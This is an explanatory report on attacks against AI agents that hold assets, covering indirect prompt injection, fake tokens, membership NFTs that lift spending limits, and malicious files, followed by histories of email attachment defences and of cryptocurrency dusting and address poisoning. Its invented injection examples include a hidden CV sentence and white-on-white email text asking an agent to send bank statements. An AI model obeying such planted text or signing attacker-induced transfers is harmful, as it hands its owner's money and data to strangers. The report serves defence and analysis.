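# Unsolicited items sent to AI agents that hold assets: attacks and defences

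## What strangers can send to an agent that holds assets

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by sending an email, paying a bill, signing a transaction or deleting a file. Some agents hold assets, such as a cryptocurrency wallet, a company's payment card or a mailbox. Anyone who knows an agent's email or wallet address can send it unsolicited tokens, files, emails, calendar invitations or messages. Most of these are harmless or merely a nuisance, but some are attacks, and an agent that accepts everything automatically can lose money or data to them before its owner notices.

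### Agents and their assets

*SoK*, a review of security in automated commerce (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), defines an autonomous financial agent by four properties. The agent runs on one or more language models and holds assets or payment instruments over time; it plans and executes transactions independently; it needs no human approval for each transaction; and it deals with outside systems such as blockchains, payment networks and other agents. The definition excludes chatbots that only give advice, trading tools that wait for a person to confirm, and older trading bots that follow fixed rules.

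The same review grades an agent's autonomy from 0 to 3. At level 0 the agent recommends and people act. At level 1 it executes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and people approve the exceptions. At level 2 it carries out a broad range of transactions under a policy, with periodic human review. At level 3 people set only the goals and constraints. The risks discussed here arise mostly at levels 2 and 3, where nobody checks a payment before it goes out.

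The assets an agent holds can include more than cryptocurrency. Mao and colleagues use "digital wallet" for blockchain wallets, for accounts in which a company keeps the money on the agent's behalf, and for payment credentials that an owner has delegated. A mailbox is also an asset, though it contains no money. The NI Cyber Security Centre points out in its *Cyber Security Awareness Month* advice to the public in Northern Ireland that someone with access to a person's email can read their banking details, write to others in their name and reset the passwords of their other accounts. An agent that can read and send its owner's mail may therefore be able to get into most of the owner's other accounts.

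Agents can hold large sums. Truth Terminal, an early agent with a following on the social network X, had a portfolio of $37.5 million in December 2024, according to *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025). The paper also contains a simple formal model of an agent. At each step the agent has a context, *c* = (*p*, *d*, *k*, *h*), where *p* is the user's request, *d* is external data, *k* is fixed background knowledge and *h* is the history of earlier interactions. A decision function *M* assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions given *c*, and the agent carries out the most probable one. The results then enter the next context. An incoming item usually arrives in *d*, so a stranger can change the input to *M* without changing the owner's request in *p*.

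### Keys, tokens and approvals

A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. On Ethereum, one of the most widely used blockchains, an ordinary account has a public address and a private key, which is a secret number of 64 hexadecimal characters. The address is derived from the key, but nobody can work backwards from the address to the key. To move funds, the owner signs a transaction with the key, and anyone can then verify the signature. This prevents strangers from faking transfers from the owner's account. Holding the key therefore counts as ownership. *Ethereum accounts*, a page of the network's documentation, states, "You never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys". For agents, a wallet is the software that holds this key and signs with it.

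Ethereum also has accounts without private keys, called smart contracts. These are programs stored on the ledger that run when a transaction reaches them. A token is an asset that a smart contract records in a table of addresses and balances, and a transfer changes two entries in the table. Most tokens follow a design that Fabian Vogelsteller proposed in 2015. *ERC-20 Token Standard* describes all units of such a token as identical. Each NFT (non-fungible token) is unique and has its own number.

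Both designs include approvals, which are standing permissions for another address to spend a wallet's tokens. The owner signs once, naming the spender and an amount, and the spender can then withdraw up to that amount without a further signature. Exchanges and other trading services depend on this. *Ethereum security and scam prevention*, a guide on the same site, warns against unlimited approvals because a contract that holds one can take all of that token from the wallet. For NFTs, the *ERC-721 Non-Fungible Token Standard* has a single command that gives an operator control of everything the owner holds in a collection.

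Receiving a token cannot by itself move the wallet's other assets, because the new token's contract can write only in its own table. To take the wallet's dollars or ether, the contract would need a signature from the wallet's key or an approval the owner had already given. In *Seeing strange or unexpected transactions in your wallet*, a help page from the wallet maker MEW, Michaels tells customers that unrequested tokens "can't hurt your wallet just by being in it". She writes that people lose funds from wallets of this type because they gave away their keys or interacted with a malicious contract.

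Receiving an NFT can run code in the recipient's wallet if the wallet is itself a smart contract. When someone sends the NFT by the standard's "safe" method, the NFT's contract calls a function in the wallet, which can accept or refuse the transfer. The recipient's side wrote that function, and a sender gains from it only if it does more than it should.

Once the owner's key has signed a transfer and the network has recorded it, getting the money back is usually impossible, because no bank or platform operator can undo an entry in the ledger. Credit card companies have a process for disputed purchases, but someone who pays in cryptocurrency usually recovers the money only if the recipient sends it back, according to *What To Know About Cryptocurrency*, a guide from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the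 two fields, describes blockchain transactions as "final by design". It also notes that Circle and Tether, which issue the largest dollar-linked tokens, can freeze tokens and have done so at the request of sanctions authorities. Michaels's statement that nobody can freeze a blockchain transaction is therefore a little too strong, although a freeze stops a thief from spending the tokens and does not in itself repay the victim.

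The signature also shows only that the transaction was signed with the key, not that the owner wanted the payment. If a stranger persuades an agent to sign, the transaction is as valid as any other.

### Why the channels are open

Email is designed to accept messages from strangers. *Internet Mail Architecture* (Crocker, 2009) describes communication without prior arrangement between authors and recipients as both a core benefit of internet mail and a core requirement for it. This allows customers, as well as swindlers, to write to a shop they have never dealt with. Calendar invitations are commonly sent by email and require only an address.

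Blockchains are even more open, because the recipient often cannot refuse a transfer. Anyone can open an account for free, without registering. Under the common token standard, a contract is not notified when tokens arrive and cannot reject them. The documentation therefore advises developers to assume that a contract may receive tokens even if it was not meant to hold any. By June 2024, people had lost at least $83.7 million worth of tokens by sending them to contracts that could not handle them. The NFT standard has a "safe" transfer method that lets a contract refuse, but the sender can instead choose a plain transfer that skips this check.

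This openness makes mass sending easy. A short program can distribute tokens to a long list of active addresses, which is how an airdrop works, and Michaels compares the result to spam. The recipient cannot rely on a token's name and symbol, because any contract may use the same ones as a well-known contract, and the NFT standard leaves it to others to work out which is genuine.

### Instructions and data in one stream

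Indirect prompt injection means planting instructions in material that an agent will read, so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker needs no access to the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model treats that sentence as an instruction instead of as data to be scored.

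SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in older software. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database executes it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that nothing entered in the form can become part of it. David C argues that language models can't be protected in the same way because they have no internal distinction between instructions and data. They process a sequence of tokens (here meaning fragments of text, not assets) and predict the next one. He doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection.

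*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), a study of methods for detecting injections, states that the owner's instructions, emails and tool output enter the network as one sequence and pass through the same layers. Developers mark the parts with labels such as "user" or "tool output". *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes labels and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

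*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines why the labels are so weak. The researchers wrapped identical passages of text in different labels and trained small classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage had. Since only the labels differed, the classifiers could learn nothing else. Yet when applied to injected text, they classified it by the role it imitated, not by its actual label. This means the model represents text that comes from the user and text that only sounds like the user in much the same way. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

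That range also shows that an injection can reach the inbox and still fail, because the model may ignore it. Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model might do so. It may register that the text came from outside, or it may recognise a trick it saw in training. Recognising tricks from training gives little protection against an unfamiliar one.

### Four ways an item can do harm

Prompt injection is the best-known danger, but an item can also cause a loss without containing any instruction. The illustrations that follow are invented.

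An item can contain text that the model obeys. For example, a bakery's agent might answer suppliers' emails and have access to the bakery's bank statements. A stranger could email an offer of flour and add, in white text on a white background, a request for any software reading the message to reply with last month's statements. The baker would not see the request, but the agent would read it and may comply. A stranger can also put such text in a token's name or description, since both are free text.

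A stranger can also send a false record that the agent trusts. Suppose an online shop's agent ships an order whenever 200 digital dollars arrive in its wallet. A stranger creates a worthless token with the same name and symbol as the real one and sends 200 units. The wallet displays them, and the agent matches the amount to the order and ships the goods. A model that never obeys planted instructions would still make this mistake, and a filter that looks for such instructions would find none. Transaction histories can be falsified too. Michaels describes attackers using token contracts to create entries for outgoing payments that the wallet never made, hoping the owner will later copy an address from one of them.

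An unsolicited token may also give an agent new privileges, because software can check which tokens a wallet holds and grant privileges accordingly. For example, a payment service might raise the daily limit from $100 to $50,000 for any wallet that contains its gold membership NFT. If an owner has kept her agent on the lower limit as a precaution, a stranger can remove that limit by buying a membership and sending it to the agent's wallet. The gift has some value and moves no money out of the wallet, but a later error or attack can now lose the owner 500 times as much in a day. The Grok and Bankr theft of May 2026, which involved a wallet tied to the chatbot Grok, was partly an attack of this kind.

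Finally, an item can contain code that runs when someone opens or uses it. For example, an accountant's agent opens a spreadsheet from an unknown sender to add up a column, and a program inside the file copies the folder where the agent keeps its passwords. A token's code can run when an agent tries to sell or swap it. If an agent tries to cash in an unfamiliar token with a high price, it sends a transaction to a contract that a stranger wrote. The contract can't move the wallet's other tokens without approval. The usual danger is that the agent signs an approval that lets an attacker take them, but it can also lose money to an inflated transaction fee.

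A single item may work in more than one of these ways. For example, a membership token could raise a limit and also carry text for the model in its description.

### What automation changes

These tricks also work on people, and several are older than AI agents. People defend themselves crudely but effectively by ignoring most of what arrives. Michaels advises customers to leave strange tokens alone, hide them from view, and check an address two or three times before paying. That advice suits somebody who looks at a wallet now and then, but an agent that sorts mail or manages a portfolio may be set up to open every message and price every token within seconds of arrival.

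Allen and colleagues argue that tiny charges for web pages never caught on because people found it tiresome to decide whether each page was worth a few cents. Agents remove this obstacle because they decide quickly and their owners can set a policy instead of approving each payment. But owners who no longer review each payment also lose a chance to notice that something is wrong.

A confidence trickster has to persuade people one at a time, but an attacker can send the same item to many agents with little extra effort. Allen and colleagues note that different AI models tend to fail in similar ways, so an item that deceives one agent may well deceive others. How much an agent can lose depends on what its owner has connected to it. David C suggests that designers assume the worst case, which is the damage an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. That may be tolerable for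 an agent that only summarises its owner's mail. An agent that can sign transfers at level 3 could lose the entire wallet, and the loss may be permanent before a person has looked at the message that caused it.

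## Email attachments since 1999: how an open channel was narrowed

Office software had a version of this problem long before AI agents did. In the late 1990s, a Word document could contain a small program that ran when the user opened the file, read the user's address book and sent email in the user's name. The software industry has spent more than 25 years closing this route, and the results give a fairly good idea of which defences work.

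### Melissa and ILOVEYOU

Melissa, a macro virus, began to spread on March 26, 1999. A macro is a small program stored inside a document, normally to automate office chores such as filling in forms. According to CERT/CC (1999), a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, Melissa arrived as a Word document attached to an email. If the recipient opened the document with macros enabled, the virus lowered Word's security settings so that later macros would run without a warning. It then mailed itself to the first 50 entries in every Outlook address book it could read, and infected the template on which Word bases new documents. The victim's own documents then carried the virus too, and the virus could email a confidential document to other people.

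By Monday Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers. CERT/CC (1999) reported that one site received 32,000 copies in 45 minutes and that some sites took their mail systems offline. Microsoft was also infected and limited its email traffic, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999).

ILOVEYOU followed in May 2000. The attachment was a script that ran when the recipient double-clicked it. It mailed itself to every entry in the victim's address books and overwrote files on the disk. Within days, CERT/CC (2000) had received reports of more than 500,000 affected computers at over 650 sites.

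Neither attack needed a bug in the software. Outlook let any program on the computer read the address book and send mail without asking the user. Windows included the Windows Scripting Host, which ran scripts on a double click, and CERT/CC noted that ILOVEYOU could not run without it. Windows could also hide the end of a file's name. The University of Queensland (2000) warned that the attachment's ".vbs" ending, which marked it as a script, might not appear on screen, leaving a name that ended in ".TXT", like a harmless text file.

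The first responses were advice and filters. Microsoft (1999) told users to delete Melissa emails without opening them. CERT/CC pointed administrators to mail filters that looked for the virus's subject line, but warned that such filters fail once a virus no longer matches the pattern. ILOVEYOU soon changed in this way, with one variant disguised as a forwarded joke and another as a receipt for a purchase. Caution about strangers helped little, because the emails usually came from people the recipient knew.

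### Checking the type, the origin and the sender

On May 15, 2000, Microsoft (2000) announced an update for Outlook that removed some of the features these attacks had relied on. The update stopped users from opening several types of attachment, including programs and batch files. It also showed a dialog box whenever another program tried to read the address book or send mail, and disabled most scripts inside emails by default. Steven Sinofsky, who ran the Office division, called it an "unprecedented step".

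The attachment block checks only a file's type, which Outlook reads from the ending of its name. Karenware (2000), a computing newsletter, complained that this stopped harmless files along with viruses. Software companies could no longer email patches to customers, animated greeting cards stopped working, and users lost access to blocked files in messages they had already received. According to *Outlook Security Update Now Available* (Slepner, 2000), Microsoft softened the update before its June release by letting administrators choose which file types to allow.

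At first, only people who downloaded the update had this protection. It was on by default from Outlook 2002, and Microsoft's *Taking Steps to Secure Outlook* puts the number of blocked file types at 71. The browser version of Outlook has its own list, which contained 104 types by 2019. Microsoft then added 38 more, mostly for Python, PowerShell and Java programs. Sophos' *Outlook on the web bans a further 38 file types* (2019) says most users would rarely need to send any of them.

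A second kind of check is based on where a file came from. In 2004, Windows XP Service Pack 2 began labelling downloaded files with their zone of origin, so that Windows could warn users who ran them later. Microsoft's *Security prompt on downloaded files in XP SP2* (2004) describes an early version. The label, now called the Mark of the Web, is a number stored alongside the file, with 3 for the internet and 1 for the local network. It doesn't show whether the file is dangerous, but other programs can use it to decide how much to trust the file.

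Protected View, which Microsoft introduced with Office 2010, is one such use. Office opens a marked document in a read-only window with few privileges and macros turned off. A malicious document can therefore do little damage until the reader clicks "Enable Editing".

Many organisations also open attachments in a sandbox, an isolated and disposable virtual computer, before delivering them. The mail system checks whether, for example, the file starts another program or contacts an unknown server. This can catch a virus nobody has seen before, because the test depends on behaviour rather than a name or a known pattern. But the harmful behaviour has to occur during the test. IBM (2024) describes email attacks its researchers saw in 2023 that unfolded in several stages, with checks along the way to screen out sandboxes. Some attackers also encrypted their PDFs and put the password in the email,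 where a person would find it but a scanner might not.

Sender authentication addresses forged addresses. Email's original design let anyone write any address in the "From" line, and three standards now limit this:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature, which shows that the signing domain takes responsibility for the message and that nobody has changed the signed parts since.
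- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM. The domain's owner can ask receivers to reject mail that fails.

Google and Yahoo began to require SPF, DKIM and DMARC from bulk senders in February 2024, and Microsoft followed for its consumer mail service in May 2025. These standards make it much harder to impersonate a bank by using its exact domain, but they don't establish that a sender is honest. A scammer who registers a similar-looking domain can pass every check, and so can one who has broken into a real mailbox. The Melissa and ILOVEYOU emails would have passed too, because they came from the victims' own accounts.

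### The macro block of 2022

The 2000 update did not block Word documents, which offices exchange all day, so the type of attachment that carried Melissa could still get through. The update made it harder for a macro to mail itself onwards, but a macro could still download other malicious software.

Macro attacks became rarer for some years, then returned in huge email campaigns from late 2014, according to Information Security Buzz's *Cybercrime Economics of Malicious Macros* (2015). By then Office disabled macros by default but displayed a warning banner with an "Enable Content" button, so attackers put instructions to click it in their documents. Trend Micro's *Email Threat Landscape Report* on 2022 states that documents with malicious macros had been the most popular way into a victim's systems for seven years.

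A better defence was available for most of that time. Office 2016 let administrators block macros in files from the internet and gave users no button to enable them. But the setting was off by default, as Sophos' *At last Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* noted when Microsoft announced in February 2022 that it would change the default.

The new default, which applies only to Office on Windows, relies on the Mark of the Web. When someone opens a marked file that contains macros, Office blocks them unless the file is in a folder that the user or the organisation has designated as safe, a trusted publisher has signed the macros, an administrator's policy allows them, or the user enabled that same file before the change. Office then shows a banner without the "Enable Content" button that used to let users run macros with a single click. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet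 are blocked by default in Office* explains that users can still override the block by opening the file's properties and ticking a box marked "Unblock".

Microsoft reversed its decision to block macros by default in July 2022, after some customers complained. Security experts objected, and the company restored the block the same month, according to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block*. Companies on the slowest update schedule received the block in January 2023.

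The email security firm Proofpoint counted almost 700 attack campaigns using Visual Basic macros in 2021, and nearly as many using an older type of Excel macro that Microsoft also moved to block, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reports that macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns using Visual Basic macros alone fell from just under 70 a month to about 21, according to Computer Weekly.

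The main rollout of the block to ordinary users started on July 27, 2022, after Proofpoint's count had ended, which complicates the usual account that the block caused the fall. Attackers evidently began to move away from macros when Microsoft announced its plans, or when it restricted the older Excel macros. A single criminal group could also shift the totals, and Proofpoint attributes a jump in March 2022 largely to the group behind the Emotet malware. Later figures are stronger evidence that the block had an effect. IBM saw 93% fewer emails with Visual Basic macro documents in 2023 than in 2022, and almost none after March 2023.

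### What attackers tried next

Many attackers switched to other file types. Over the same nine months, Proofpoint's count of campaigns using Windows shortcuts or container files, such as disk images and compressed archives, rose by nearly 175%. The count for shortcut files alone rose by 1,675%, though from a low base. Containers were attractive partly because Windows applied the Mark of the Web to the container when it arrived, but a document extracted from it could be unmarked. The new default did not apply to unmarked documents.

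Microsoft and the makers of security software responded to each of these. Microsoft added disk images to the blocked list for the browser version of Outlook at the end of May 2022, according to an update to its *Changes to File Types Blocked in Outlook on the web* (2019). That November it changed Windows so that files inside a disk image inherit the mark. In 2023 disk images in the main format made up only 3% of the malicious containers IBM saw. Several groups tried attachments for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, in early 2023, but nearly all gave up after Microsoft blocked dangerous files embedded in notes. Use of another technique, in which a web page attached to the email assembles a malicious file on the victim's computer, fell by 96% in a year, which IBM attributes to better detection.

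Attackers had relied on macros for years, but some of these replacements lasted only months. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes a criminal market with no single reliable technique, in which groups experiment and copy whatever seems to work. That probably makes attacks more expensive, because groups have to keep developing new methods. But neither company's figures show how many people were infected, so we can't tell from them how much total harm fell.

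By the end of 2023, many of the groups IBM tracks had moved to links, either in the email itself or in an attached PDF. IBM says this is because nobody can block all emails with links or PDFs, which legitimate senders use constantly. Legitimate use also explains much of the earlier history. Hardly anyone emails disk images for legitimate reasons, so Microsoft could block them within months of their becoming popular with attackers. Businesses depended on macros, so the default block on them came 23 years after Melissa.

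### Files that attack the program reading them

Blocking macros doesn't stop a file that exploits a bug in the program that opens it. The most common exploit in the malicious emails IBM saw in 2023 used a flaw in Office's Equation Editor that Microsoft had fixed in November 2017, so anyone who had installed the fix was safe from it. Bugs that the software's maker doesn't yet know about are harder to defend against, particularly if the program opens files without waiting for the user.

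FORCEDENTRY was a zero-click attack on Apple's iMessage, meaning that the victim had only to receive the message. User training would not have helped, because the user made no decision. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found the attack on a Saudi activist's iPhone and published its findings in September 2021. It attributed the attack to NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments. The phone processed the message's attachments automatically. Their names ended in ".gif", but they were PDFs, and Apple's software chose how to read them by their contents. Reading them as PDFs invoked an old image decoder with a memory error, which the attacker could use to take control of the phone.

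Apple had introduced BlastDoor in 2020 to contain such attacks. BlastDoor is an isolated process that unpacks incoming iMessages. It has almost no access to the rest of the phone, so an attacker who takes it over still has to break out of it. Apple wrote most of it in Swift, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. FORCEDENTRY avoided BlastDoor because the phone automatically handled GIF images in a different process with weaker restrictions. Google's Project Zero, a team that studies unknown vulnerabilities, traced this path with help from Apple. Apple fixed the bug in September 2021 and moved the decoding of these images into BlastDoor with iOS 15.

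Lockdown Mode, which Apple released in 2022, goes further by removing features. It is an optional setting for people who may be targets of spyware, such as journalists and dissidents. Among other restrictions, it blocks most message attachments other than certain images, video and audio, and turns off link previews, so an attacker can send files to fewer programs. In 2023 Citizen Lab reported BLASTPASS, another zero-click attack on iMessage, and said that both it and Apple's security team believed Lockdown Mode would have blocked the attack. The mode is inconvenient enough that Apple recommends it to very few people.

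### Which measures lasted

Changes to defaults have the best record. Microsoft offered its macro protection as an option from 2016, yet macro attacks flourished until it made the same protection the default, after which they nearly disappeared. This is almost a natural experiment. Isolation also seems to have lasted, since both Microsoft and Apple have kept extending it, but its effect is harder to quantify because the evidence comes from individual attacks rather than trials.

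Large trials of user training have had poor results. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees of a large company over 15 months. Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords or get people to run malicious software. Three of the eight emails carried attachments, and employees failed if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password or enabling macros. Half of the employees were shown a training page when they failed, and the other half were not. The group with training went on to commit 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the group without. The training was voluntary, and the researchers suggest that it may have given people a false sense of security.

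A later trial found that training helped slightly. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health through eight months of simulated phishing. Employees in the training groups clicked on the links 1.7 percentage points less often, on average, than those in the control group. The choice of email mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 31% fell for one about vacation policy. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, which may partly explain the small effect. Employees who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

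*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined why the same people keep clicking, using data on 19,341 university employees who saw a training page after each click on a simulated email. Employees who had clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for the others. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. After allowing for these, the researchers estimated that a click followed by training raised the chance of clicking again by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. With no untrained group, the study can't separate the effect of the training from that of the click. Pages that urged people to report suspicious emails, or explained how such emails play on emotions, largely removed the increase.

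Warnings can prevent about two-thirds of mistakes, which is better than their reputation suggests. Lain and colleagues also tested a short notice above the simulated emails saying that the message looked suspicious. Employees who saw no notice committed 2,994 dangerous actions, against 998 in a group of similar size that saw one. A longer notice with specific reasons reduced the number to 893, which was not a significant improvement. The "Enable Content" banner was also a warning, yet macro attacks remained common for years. One likely reason is that the banner appeared on harmless files too, so people who used macros at work learned to click through it. The notices in the trial appeared on simulated attacks, whereas a company's filter would first have to identify the real ones. Even with a notice, roughly one email in 40 led to a dangerous action, which is enough for an attacker who writes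 to thousands of people.

Employees were more useful for reporting suspicious emails. The company in the same trial added a button for this, and the researchers concluded that the company could use the reports to detect a new campaign within minutes of its launch. This works even if most employees miss the attack, because a few alert ones can warn everyone else.

### Attachments in 2025 and 2026

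Attackers still use email attachments, but they can no longer count on an ordinary office document to run code when someone opens it. Many malicious attachments now send the reader to a website, which may ask for a password or offer a download. Recent examples include SVG files, which are images that can contain links and scripts. According to SC Media, the security firm Trustwave reported that phishing with SVG files rose by 1,800% between April 2024 and early 2025. In September 2025 Microsoft began blocking the display of SVG images inside emails in two versions of Outlook. The change affected fewer than 0.1% of images, and Microsoft still allows SVG attachments (Microsoft, 2025).

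The lists of blocked file types are still growing, but types are often added well after attackers have started using them. Microsoft's *Update to Default blocked file types in Outlook web* (2025) announced that two rarely used types would be added in July 2025. According to Techzine's *Microsoft makes Outlook safer with more attachment blocking*, attackers had been exploiting Windows' handling of one of them, a type of saved search, since June 2022.

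Most of these defences check for a risky file type, an untrusted origin, a forged sender or suspicious program behaviour. An email with plain-text instructions for an AI assistant may have none of these, and the assistant may read it before its owner does.

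## Dust transfers and lookalike addresses

Wallets cannot reject incoming payments, and since at least 2018 attackers have exploited this by sending people tiny or zero-value transfers. The earliest of these attacks revealed which addresses a person owned. In a later kind, address poisoning, the attacker puts their own address into the victim's payment history, hoping the victim will pay it by mistake. Victims have sent attackers well over $150 million this way.

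### Dusting on Bitcoin

A Bitcoin balance consists of separate coins, one for each payment received, which may be at different addresses. People who want privacy use a new address for every payment, so that strangers can't tell that the coins have one owner. But if no single coin is large enough for a purchase, the wallet combines several in one transaction. Anyone can then see on the public ledger which addresses the coins came from, and infer that those addresses belong to the same person.

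In a dusting attack, a stranger sends a tiny coin, called dust, to an address and waits for the wallet to spend it along with other coins. In *Support not reusing addresses*, RHavar (2017) asked the developers of Bitcoin Core, a widely used wallet, for a defence against this. RHavar wrote that someone who knew one of a user's addresses could keep sending dust to it and learn more about the user whenever the wallet spent the dust with the user's other coins.

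The usual defence is to leave the dust unspent. In October 2018, the makers of Samourai Wallet warned users about dusting and advised them to mark the tiny payments "Do Not Spend" (CryptoGlobe, 2018). Bitcoin Core added an option for avoiding reused addresses in 2019 and a lasting block on spending unwanted coins in 2021, according to Bitcoin Optech's *Output linking*. These features help only people who know about them. According to CoinDesk, other users can either keep the clutter or merge the dust with their other coins and lose some privacy.

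The "do not spend" marks are stored in the wallet program, so they can disappear if the owner restores the wallet from its keys in a different program. Bitcoin Optech (2026) describes a proposal to dispose of dust by spending it separately from other funds, with the whole amount going to transaction fees. But a wallet that disposed of several pieces at once could reveal that they had the same owner.

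Loporchio, Bernasconi and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Bitcoin gathering dust?* that Bitcoin dust came mainly from betting services. Suspected attacks made up a minority of the transactions that created dust, but contributed disproportionately to exposing who owned which addresses.

### How address poisoning works

Ethereum users normally keep the same address for a long time, so people often find a payee's address by looking up their last payment to that payee. An address is 40 hexadecimal characters long, and most wallets show only the first and last few.

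Suppose Maria pays a supplier 10,000 USDC (a token worth one dollar), and her wallet shows the supplier's address as 0x4F2a...91c7. An attacker's software detects the payment on the ledger, finds an address with the same beginning and end, and adds it to Maria's transaction history. The next time she pays the supplier, she may copy the wrong address. The attacker doesn't need access to her wallet, because she signs the payment herself.

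Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, describe three ways to create the false entry:

- In a dust-value transfer, the lookalike address sends Maria a tiny amount of real USDC, which appears in her history as a payment received.
- In a zero-value transfer, the attacker uses the real USDC contract to move zero tokens from Maria to the lookalike address. Moving any larger amount would require her approval, but popular token contracts let anyone move zero. Her history then shows a payment from her to the attacker.
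- In a fake-token transfer, the attacker creates a worthless token with a similar name and programs its contract to record a payment of 10,000 from Maria to the lookalike address. The amount matches her real payment.

Zero-value and fake-token transfers are especially deceptive because they make it look as if Maria has paid the address before. Of the attempts that Tsuchiya and colleagues found, 55% used zero-value transfers, 44% used fake-token transfers, and less than 2% used dust-value transfers.

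Attackers create a lookalike address by generating random keys until one produces a suitable address, and each additional matching character makes this 16 times harder. If an attacker is willing to imitate any one of *r* addresses, matching *d* characters takes about 16^*d* / *r* attempts on average. Tsuchiya and colleagues estimated that, with *r* at one million, a 14-character match would take less than two days on one server processor and cost about $43. Several of the largest groups reached 14 characters. One group reached 20, which would have taken a single graphics processor about 27,000 days, at a rental cost of up to $1.7 million.

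Showing six characters at each end of an address instead of four would give little protection, because attackers can already match more than that easily. People need to check the whole address, or have software do it for them.

### Two years of attempts

Tsuchiya and colleagues searched the ledgers of Ethereum and BSC (Binance Smart Chain, a similar network with lower fees) from July 2022 to June 2024. They looked for people who had paid one address and then, usually within 20 minutes, had a suspicious transfer between them and another address with the same first three and last four characters. They counted a theft only if the victim then sent real tokens to the lookalike address. In a check against another team's data, the method found 97.2% of the known lookalike addresses and flagged no innocent ones.

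The researchers found 270 million attempts against 17 million addresses. Of the attempts, 6,633 succeeded, or about one in 40,700. Losses were at least $83.8 million, or about 31 cents for every attempt made.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 17.4 million | 252.7 million | 270.1 million |
| Addresses targeted | 1.3 million | 16.1 million | 17.4 million |
| Successful attempts | 1,738 | 4,895 | 6,633 |
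| Attempts per success | 10,000 | 51,600 | 40,700 |
| Total stolen | $79.3 million | $4.5 million | $83.8 million |
| Stolen per attempt | $4.57 | 1.8 cents | 31 cents |
| Approximate cost per attempt | $1 | 1 cent | |

BSC had about 15 times as many attempts as Ethereum, but 95% of the losses were on Ethereum. Transaction fees explain much of this difference. An attempt that brings in two cents on average is worth making if it costs one cent, but not if it costs a dollar. Low fees therefore let attackers target people with little money, and the median theft on BSC was only $85.

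Attackers on Ethereum try repeatedly, so the risk to a targeted address is higher than the success rate of one in 10,000 attempts. They made about 13 attempts for each address they targeted, and roughly one targeted address in 890 lost money.

The losses were also uneven. The median theft on Ethereum was about $2,200, but the largest was $20 million, a quarter of the total. (Tether froze the thief's address within an hour.) The 30 largest thefts accounted for two-thirds of the Ethereum losses. Without them, the average attempt would have brought in about $1.49, not much more than the fee.

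This probably explains why attackers prefer wealthy and active targets. Their targets tended to have larger balances than ordinary users of the same tokens, and the number of transfers an address had made correlated strongly (0.7) with the number of attacks it received. The seven largest groups on Ethereum each took more than they spent on fees and dust. The most profitable spent $2.7 million and took $29 million.

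The total of $83.8 million is a lower bound because the researchers counted only thefts of a few dollar-linked tokens. Guan and Li (2024), in *Characterizing Ethereum Address Poisoning Attack*, confirmed losses of $82 million to $90 million on Ethereum alone between November 2022 and February 2024. They estimated that attackers had paid $25.5 million in fees, using one fixed rate to convert the fees to dollars. Tsuchiya and colleagues used the exchange rate on the day of each attack and got $14.9 million for the same period, so the attacks were probably more profitable than Guan and Li thought.

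Lookalike addresses have appeared on Bitcoin too, but in much smaller numbers. In *Bitcoin Address Poisoning Attacks*, Lopp found just under 48,000 suspicious transactions over 18 months from July 2023. Bitcoin users rarely pay the same address twice, so they have less reason to copy one from their transaction history.

### The Fusaka upgrade and a $50 million mistake

Ethereum's fees fell after its Fusaka upgrade on December 3, 2025, and dust transfers rose. Etherscan's *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum* compares the 90 days before the upgrade with the 90 days after it. Transfers of less than a cent increased from 4.2 million to 29.9 million in USDT, Tether's dollar token, and from 2.6 million to 14.9 million in USDC. Transfers above one cent remained fairly stable, so ordinary growth in payments does not explain the rise.

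Etherscan, which runs a popular website for viewing the ledger, says that some dust has legitimate causes but that a large portion is probably poisoning. Its figures suggest how cluttered a payment history can become. One Etherscan user received more than 89 email alerts about poisoning transfers shortly after making two payments. The figures do not show how many people the transfers deceived.

Address poisoning was already a burden on the network before the upgrade. *There Will Be Spam* (Pahari, Messias and Torres, 2026) examined transactions that changed no balances or stored data on the ledger, apart from the fee. Address poisoning accounted for 53% of those that ran without an error on Ethereum between September 2023 and July 2025.

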